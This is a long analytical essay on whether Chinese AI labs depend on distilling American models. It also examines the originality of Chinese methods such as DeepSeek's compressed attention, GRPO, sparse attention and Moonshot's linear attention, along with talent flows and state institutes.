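In private, Chinese officials gave a better answer, telling the US Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Distillation is indeed standard, and Anthropic concedes that labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not illegal either, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

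China's commerce ministry has also claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That would not always be equivalent to Chinese labs distilling American models, because some Chinese developers allow distillation, as DeepSeek explicitly does in its licence for R1.

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming job, then trained a smaller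 model to do the planning.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no government document that instructed companies to distil American models.

The review is good evidence that distillation is a normal part of Chinese AI development. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because in its published examples researchers trained small models for particular jobs, often with teacher models that were already old. A company that had distilled a rival's best model for its own flagship would have little reason to publish this.

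Some analysts think efficiency explains more of the progress. Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways for a model to relate the parts of a text to one another with about a tenth of the calculations. This saving comes from the model's design, so a lab could not get it simply by training on Claude's answers.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure in this dispute comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

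2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

Pretraining took almost all of that time. Another model's answers would be most useful in the later stages, which taught V3 to follow instructions and reason, but those stages took only 5,000 chip-hours, worth about $10,000.

The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and did no better. Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters for every token, because it uses all 405 billion while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so V3's design accounts for nearly all the difference in chip-hours. Distillation might help explain why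 V3 was so good for its cost, but not why the run was so short.

DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. At $30,000 each, for example, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. Just Security points out that the hundreds of millions of dollars American executives talk about probably include hardware, staff and research. Many people compared the two kinds of figure anyway and concluded that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for a tiny fraction of the American cost.

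The three American agencies call the figure "misleading" for another reason: it excludes the true cost of data obtained through distillation. They presumably mean what American labs spent developing models that could produce such data, since the price DeepSeek paid for it would have been small. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 5,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, all the answers would have cost about $11,000. The agencies have a reasonable point about who paid for the research, but they offered no estimate of the amount.

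Of the American models that the agencies list as targets of DeepSeek's distillation campaign, only the older GPT-4 models could have contributed to the original V3, which is the version the $5.6 million covers. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, and the agencies trace the campaign back only to late 2024. Most of the listed models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out in 2025, though they may have helped DeepSeek with later versions of V3.

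### How to tell what a lab has borrowed

In the forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. They think the most important question is what the gap would look like if American labs slowed down, and they single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and seems relatively easy to fix. The cleanest way to measure its contribution would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Chinese labs could do this, at least on a small scale, but they have no reason to publish the result.

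The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, yet CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May. The Shanghai experiment also showed that a few thousand well-chosen answers can noticeably change a model's behaviour. It also doesn't prove much when a Chinese model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, because the internet is full of text that those chatbots wrote.

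The labs' responses to changes in access are more informative. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Constantin, Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Both labs evidently valued the models' answers, but that doesn't show that the answers were the main reason for their progress.

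There are early signs that Chinese progress has slowed as American labs tighten access, which is a better test of how much it depends on their models. The Business Times reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese development and contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month. It built that model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. The release shows that Z.ai can still make progress, but not how much faster it would have progressed with answers from American models.

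The new chip rule could also cause a general slowdown, but comparing skills would help to separate the two causes. A chip shortage should hold a lab back in nearly everything, whereas a shortage of answers from American models should hurt most in the skills for which Chinese labs were collecting them, such as coding with agents, and least in contest mathematics, where a computer can check the student model's own attempts. If the next Chinese flagships fall further behind in agent work but keep up in mathematics, distillation was probably important. If Google's models turn out to be nearly as good for distillation, however, the slowdown could be small even if distillation matters a great deal.

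### Whether a student can pass its teacher

"The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Huang and colleagues argue in more technical terms that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. They also worry that labs that rely on distillation will not learn to develop new methods themselves.

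A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would copy its mistakes too, so it would be no better than the teacher. But filtering the teacher's answers can let the student surpass it. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 40% of the time, and the developer collects eight independent answers to each problem. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. If the developer can check the answers and keeps only the correct ones, the student learns from much better answers than the teacher usually produces. It may then solve such problems more than 40% of the time.

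A student model can also learn from the best answers of several teachers, or go on to learn by reinforcement. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself until it could beat the best human players. This worked because the rules of Go determine who wins. Programs and mathematical answers are also fairly easy to check, unlike business plans or research ideas.

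Kimi K3 may already be better at building web pages than a model it was distilled from. People preferred its pages to those of Claude Fable 5, one of the models that the American agencies say Moonshot distilled. If the agencies are right, Bessent's "never" is too strong, at least for single skills.

Passing the leader overall is much harder, partly because distillation takes time. If a lab needs three months to collect answers, train on them and release the result, what it learned from the teacher is at least three months old by then. It is older still if the American lab used the model privately first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distillation also helps less as the gap closes, because a teacher only slightly better than the student has few answers worth copying. A Chinese lab that caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic would gain almost nothing from their models and would have to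 find the next improvement itself.

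## Whether Chinese labs produce fundamental research

Chinese labs have developed several new methods that labs in other countries use. Most make models cheaper to train or run, and all build on earlier Western work, so people who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about how original the research is.

### What would count

Fundamental research in AI produces new methods or explanations, while applied work uses or refines known ones. A new method can be an architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside a model), such as the Transformer, or a way of training a model, such as learning from human preferences. An explanation can be just as useful. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and compute grow, and other labs have used that finding to plan their training runs ever since.

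In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka notes how similar recent models still are to GPT-2, from 2019, and wonders whether labs have only polished the same foundations. By that standard, hardly anyone in China or the United States has done fundamental work on architecture since the Transformer in 2017. Even the Transformer relied on attention, a technique researchers in Montreal had introduced three years earlier.

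A more useful test is whether a method solves a problem that other labs have, and whether labs with alternatives choose to use it. This test favours labs that publish, because outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI uses DeepSeek's ideas, or whether it had them first.

### Liang Wenfeng's argument

In a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng said people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought Chinese technology companies had spent 30 years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from the West. In his view, a company can copy a technology without joining the community that developed it. He said Chinese chip designers, for example, struggle because they have only second-hand information about where the technology is going.

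Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, a fourfold disadvantage is about nine months of progress. That delay is tolerable, but Liang argued that a company that only imitates never gets rid of it.

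He thought China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people to produce new ideas. He did not see money as the obstacle, since companies such as ByteDance and Tencent had plenty. Investors and large companies had looked at ChatGPT, decided the gap was too big, and turned to applications. The only outside obstacle he named was the ban on advanced chips.

DeepSeek's compressed attention memory began with a young researcher's personal interest. After studying how attention had developed, the researcher thought of designing an alternative, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. Anyone at the company could use its training chips without asking permission.

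Liang was also advertising for recruits, and it is hard to tell whether companies follow because they lack confidence or because they have sensibly calculated that following is cheaper. For most Chinese companies in 2024, it probably was. His argument is more persuasive about the few companies that want to lead, because they cannot learn to do original research by waiting until they need it.

### Experts and compressed memory

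An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The idea dates from 1991, and Google began applying it to large language models in 2017.

DeepSeek's version, published in January 2024, uses a larger number of smaller experts, which gives the router more possible combinations. It also keeps some experts switched on for every token, to hold knowledge that is always useful. In DeepSeek's own test, a model of this kind performed about as well as the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model with roughly 40% of the computation.

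Routers tend to overuse a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Labs usually dealt with this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training goal, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a method that adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, the method lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their output counts, so it interferes less with what the model learns.

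The compressed memory, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the amount of data a model has to store as it writes. The model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. For every earlier token it stores "keys", which it compares with the new token, and "values", which it averages, weighted by how well the keys match. These take up more of the chip's memory as a conversation gets longer.

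For each token, each of V3's 61 layers computes 128 keys and 128 values, each a list of 128 numbers. Storing these at two bytes per number would take about 4 megabytes per token, or 512 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. V3 instead stores 512 numbers per layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and another 64 that record the token's position. The same text then takes about 9 gigabytes.

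This 57-fold saving overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because by 2024 few labs still stored everything. Many used a 2023 Google method in which several sets share the same keys and values. With eight shared sets, V3 would have needed about 32 gigabytes, so DeepSeek's advantage was between threefold and fourfold. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 4.5-fold for Ring-2.5-1T, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group.

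Moonshot openly based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's architecture and scaled it up to a trillion parameters, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Raschka counts 36 models that use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) or a close variant. Two are from Mistral in France and one is from Sarvam in India, which is clear evidence that labs abroad found the technique useful.

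MLA also requires extra calculation when the model reads a long prompt. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that every leading open lab except Moonshot had moved away from MLA for this reason. This seems exaggerated. One of the firm's examples, GLM-5.2, is on Raschka's list, and Z.ai used MLA again in GLM-5.4 that November, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

### R1's reinforcement learning

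OpenAI showed in September 2024, with its o1 models, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, but it did not explain how. DeepSeek published a working method four months later. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it took a version of V3 that had not been trained to follow instructions and used reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

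The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. If *R* is the score of one answer, its "advantage" is

*A* = *R* − (the group's average score).

If the model generates 16 answers to a problem and four are right, then with one point for each right answer, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the right answers slightly more probable and those in the wrong answers slightly less probable. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the lab needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

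Before GRPO, the usual method was one OpenAI had published in 2017. It trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model would do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of the model's answers, which saves the memory and computation the second network needed. DeepSeek later said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

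fafi25, in *The Foundation Nobody Owns*, calls GRPO a default across the field. That is one blogger's judgement, but Mistral adopted a version of it for its first reasoning model in June 2025, and many academic groups have used it. DeepSeek has also had to repair it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a term that could make training unstable, and excludes some wrong answers that the model, having changed since it wrote them, would now be unlikely to give.

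It is easier to show that R1's methods were adopted than that they were original. OpenAI had already shown that the goal was reachable, and Moonshot published a similar method within days of DeepSeek, which suggests that several labs were close to the same result. But DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without starting from examples of reasoning, and it published its method.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem and found that the original models eventually solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at reasoning they could already do. Their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. A paper on attention by Alibaba's Qwen team was among the winners.

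### Sparse attention in V3.2

MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. V3.2 reduces this work with what DeepSeek calls sparse attention. A small component called the indexer, which takes little compute, scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores.

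DeepSeek added this to an existing model in two stages. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict how much weight full attention would give each token. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

Near the end of a 128,000-token text, the main attention makes about a sixtieth as many comparisons as before. The total saving is smaller because the indexer still scans all the preceding text. If the indexer needs a tenth as much computation as full attention, for example, total computation falls by a factor of between eight and nine. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer accounts for a significant share of the computation in long texts, and explores whether layers could share its results.

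When DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, it cut its prices by more than half. *DeepSeek-V3.2* found no substantial loss of quality, and the new version scored four points higher than its predecessor on one independent test of long documents. DeepSeek's next model, V4, compresses groups of tokens before selecting among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory.

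The idea of looking at only some tokens predates DeepSeek's work. OpenAI published a version in 2019, and Mistral, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss limited some of their layers to a window of recent tokens, as Chen Zhang describes. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the selection depend on the content and to show that this works in a large commercial model. The clearest adopters so far are Chinese. Z.ai uses the method in its GLM-5 models, and Moonshot uses it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

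### Moonshot's hybrid linear attention

Moonshot's approach to long texts is more radical, because most layers of its newest models do not keep a record of each token at all. They keep one table of numbers, *S*, of fixed size, and update it as they read. For a token with key *k* and value *v*, the basic rule is

*S*ₙₑw = *S* + *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ,

where *Sk* is what the table currently returns for that key and *β* sets the size of the correction. If the table already returns the right value, nothing changes. Otherwise the rule corrects the entry without adding a new one. Calculation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, hence the name "linear attention", and the memory does not grow.

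A model that stores information in a table of fixed size has to discard some of it. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole table at one rate. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention gives each part its own rate, so some information can last while the rest fades quickly, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. It still uses a single number to control how strongly the model corrects the table, which could be improved.

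Because a table cannot reliably preserve every detail, Moonshot makes every fourth layer an ordinary attention layer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a 48-billion-parameter model built this way with one that used full attention and the same training recipe. The hybrid scored higher on every task tested, used up to 75% less memory and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The memory saving follows from the design, since only a quarter of the layers store data that grows with the context. The better scores are more surprising, and they come from Moonshot's own tests of a fairly small model.

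Kimi K3 later used the same design at 2.8 trillion parameters, which removes most of the doubt about whether it works at scale. Success was not assured. MiniMax built a large model with a different form of linear attention in January 2025, then returned to full attention that October because linear attention, though it uses less compute, did worse at multi-step reasoning.

This line of research is international. Researchers in Switzerland developed linear attention for Transformers in 2020 and combined it with the correction rule a year later. Songlin Yang of MIT worked with Nvidia researchers on Gated DeltaNet and also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*. American companies had built their own hybrids, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Zyphra's Zamba2. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares these and two other model families.

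Z.ai has used Moonshot's method in GLM-5.3-Flash. Outside China, most of the interest so far has come from researchers. *Complex KDA* (2026), by a largely European group, analyses and extends the method, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for a new design.

| Method | Reported result | Main earlier work | Known users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
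| DeepSeek's small experts (2024) | About 40% of a dense model's calculation | Google's expert models | Moonshot, Mistral |
| Compressed memory, MLA (2024) | 3 to 5 times less memory than shared keys | Google's shared keys and values | Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral, Sarvam |
| R1's reinforcement learning (2025) | Contest score from 15.6% to 71.0% | OpenAI's 2017 algorithm; o1 | Mistral, many academic groups |
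| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (2025) | Prices cut by more than half | OpenAI's 2019 method; sliding windows | Z.ai, Moonshot |
| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | Up to 75% less memory | Swiss and American linear attention | Z.ai |

### How original this is

All five methods solved problems that other labs had, and other labs adopted them, so they are more than imitation. But all five improve a kind of model that Google designed and OpenAI proved worth scaling. No Chinese lab has yet made a contribution that opened a research direction as important as either of those did.

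Chinese labs have departed most from standard designs in how a model's layers pass information to one another. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab developed this "residual connection" for image recognition in 2015. ByteDance researchers later widened the running total into several parallel streams, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers. DeepSeek's V4 restricts how the streams mix so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. In Moonshot's K3, each layer draws selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, which SemiAnalysis reports makes training 1.25 times as efficient.

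At a sixfold annual pace, a factor of 1.25 is about six weeks of progress. In its announcement of Kimi K3 (2026), Moonshot says that new designs, data and training methods together gave the model about 2.5 times K2's efficiency. Moonshot had released K2 a year earlier, so this looks slower than the sixfold rate for the field. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Ho and colleagues worked from benchmark scores and Moonshot describes its figure as "scaling efficiency". Still, the figures give little reason to think that Moonshot is inventing methods faster than its American rivals.

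Chinese labs also continue to borrow ideas from abroad. K3's arrangement of experts builds on an Nvidia design, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The American researcher Keller Jordan developed Muon, the training algorithm behind Moonshot's gains in token efficiency. Moonshot made it work for large models, and DeepSeek then used it for V4.

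The newest Chinese designs are riskier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, uses 8 billion parameters per token to read input and 16 billion to write output, and has a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.4 sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice. Google researchers tried reusing layers in 2018, so this is another old idea at a new scale. It should be clear within a year or so whether other labs will copy either design.

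### Spending and papers

China's basic research looks weaker in national statistics than in these examples. It made up about 7% of the country's research and development spending in 2025, below the previous Five-Year Plan's target of 8%. The American share is about 15%.

That difference matters for Chinese science as a whole, but it is a poor guide to AI. Much of the American total goes to medicine and the life sciences. Statisticians also define basic research as work with no particular application in view. DeepSeek designed MLA to save memory, so a strict statistician would probably classify it as applied research, even though other labs have built on it.

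China does better when measured by published papers. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, it produced 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and received a similar share of citations, more than any other country. Of the 100 most cited papers of that year, 50 came from American institutions, down from 64 two years earlier, and 34 came from Chinese ones. China's share of the top papers was therefore larger than its share of all papers, which contradicts the common view that it publishes many papers but few good ones.

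Secrecy probably explains some of that decline. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, so nobody can cite it, whereas thousands of papers cite R1. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Chinese labs also publish selectively, usually revealing more about their architectures than about their training data. As American labs publish less, citation counts will increasingly overstate China's position at the frontier, even if they describe university research fairly well.

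### Where researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022, a group it took to be roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But only 28% worked in China, up from 11% in 2019, while 42% worked in the United States. Among the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

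China's gains have come more from researchers who never left than from those who returned. Liang said in 2024 that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 had no returnees from overseas and consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working in the United States six years later.

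Researchers who return to China can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Princeton, where he worked with Google researchers on ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. Much of today's agent software works in a similar way. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. Wu Yonghui took charge of ByteDance's basic AI research earlier in 2025, after 17 years at Google.

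Such moves make news partly because they are unusual. A different researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because he objected to its statements about China, but he went to Google DeepMind. The Yao who joined Tencent could not bring a whole laboratory with him, and at OpenAI he had far more compute and many more colleagues who knew what he knew. It is too early to say how much Tencent has gained.

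Counts of conference papers leave out some of the most important researchers, because those at closed labs may publish nothing for years. The MacroPolo figures also date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. They are best used as evidence that talented graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University increasingly have good reasons to stay in China.

### The state institutes

Several Chinese state institutes pursue AGI using methods the companies have mostly ignored. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and would rather build a crow, which can work out how to use passing cars to crack nuts. The institute therefore tries to give machines goals, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to learn from few examples.

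In January 2024 BIGAI showed Tong Tong, a simulated child that moves around a virtual home and sets itself tasks such as wiping up spilled milk. The institute said Tong Tong had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old. BIGAI's researchers also designed a test of general intelligence that suits this approach. A demonstration in the institute's own virtual world is weak evidence of general ability, and no major lab is known to have adopted BIGAI's methods.

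Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, is closer to the mainstream. It develops the Intern family of open models and a widely used set of tools for evaluating models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues for reaching AGI by combining broad ability with deep expertise in particular fields, above all science. Its scientific model Intern-S1, released in July 2025, used Alibaba's Qwen3 as its language component. This made sense for a laboratory interested in science, but it meant that a state institute was building on a company's model.

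Wuhan is trying to develop AI that learns by acting in the world. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), the Georgetown centre CSET describes how local government, universities, branches of Beijing institutes and companies such as Huawei are putting AI into the city's factories and services. They are also building a large simulation of society. They hope real-world data will make the systems more general. CSET regards this as a possible alternative route to AGI that Americans have overlooked, but it mostly documents plans and deployments rather than new methods.

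Other labs have adopted much less from the institutes than from DeepSeek or Moonshot. That may be an unfair measure of BIGAI, whose ideas would take longer to pay off. Neural networks were also unfashionable for decades. But after six years, one might expect BIGAI to have at least a partial result that outsiders could test and wanted to use.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018, may have been the state's most useful institute because it trained people for AI companies. In 2021 it organised Wu Dao, a series of very large models. Tang Jie led the project and Yang Zhilin worked on it. Few people use Wu Dao today, but Tang founded Zhipu and Yang later founded Moonshot.

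### Scarcity, openness and state money

The chip shortage may have prompted these inventions, since nearly all of them save memory or calculation. It led directly to at least one of them. The H800's connections to other chips were slow, so DeepSeek arranged V3's training so that the chips calculate while they exchange data, which hides most of the delay.

The shortage of chips probably influenced which problems Chinese researchers chose more than it made them original. DeepSeek had better access to chips than other Chinese start-ups. Its parent company had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the US export controls began, and no other Chinese company outside the technology giants had that many. The staff of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could test ideas without asking permission because they had enough chips. Google, which has more compute than anyone, also invented many of the efficiency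 methods that DeepSeek improved.

Limited compute also rules out some research. *DeepSeek-V3.2* blames the lag of open models partly on using too little compute after pretraining, and suggests that more would improve reasoning. A lab with limited compute can find a more efficient form of attention, but it is unlikely to be the first to discover what happens when reinforcement learning gets ten times as much compute. OpenAI's o1 came from roughly that kind of experiment.

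The case for open publication is stronger. Z.ai built GLM-5.3-Flash by combining Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and method of connecting layers, which it could do only because both companies had published their work. After Moonshot released its program for running Kimi Delta Attention, an independent programmer made it faster on Nvidia's H100, and vLLM's developers improved that version within a day. Liang thought publication also helped with recruitment, because researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work.

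American labs can use the same papers, so openness gives China no exclusive advantage. Liang accepted this in 2024. He thought secrecy would protect a lab only temporarily, and that a lab's lasting advantage was a team that could keep producing ideas. If Beijing does restrict access to its best models and extends the restrictions to technical papers, Chinese labs would lose some of what they now learn from one another.

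State money has mostly reached these researchers late or indirectly. DeepSeek published all the work described here up to V4 before any state fund owned shares in the company. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that the premier's office invited Liang to a symposium on government policy in January 2025, but V3 was already out by then. Funds that invest after a success can pay for more chips, but they do little for unknown researchers with unusual ideas about attention.

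Public money did pay for much of those researchers' education, because most of the universities that trained DeepSeek's young staff are state institutions. Zhipu grew directly out of one. The state funded these researchers years before anyone could have known they were likely to redesign the attention mechanism, and no official had to choose the right method in advance.
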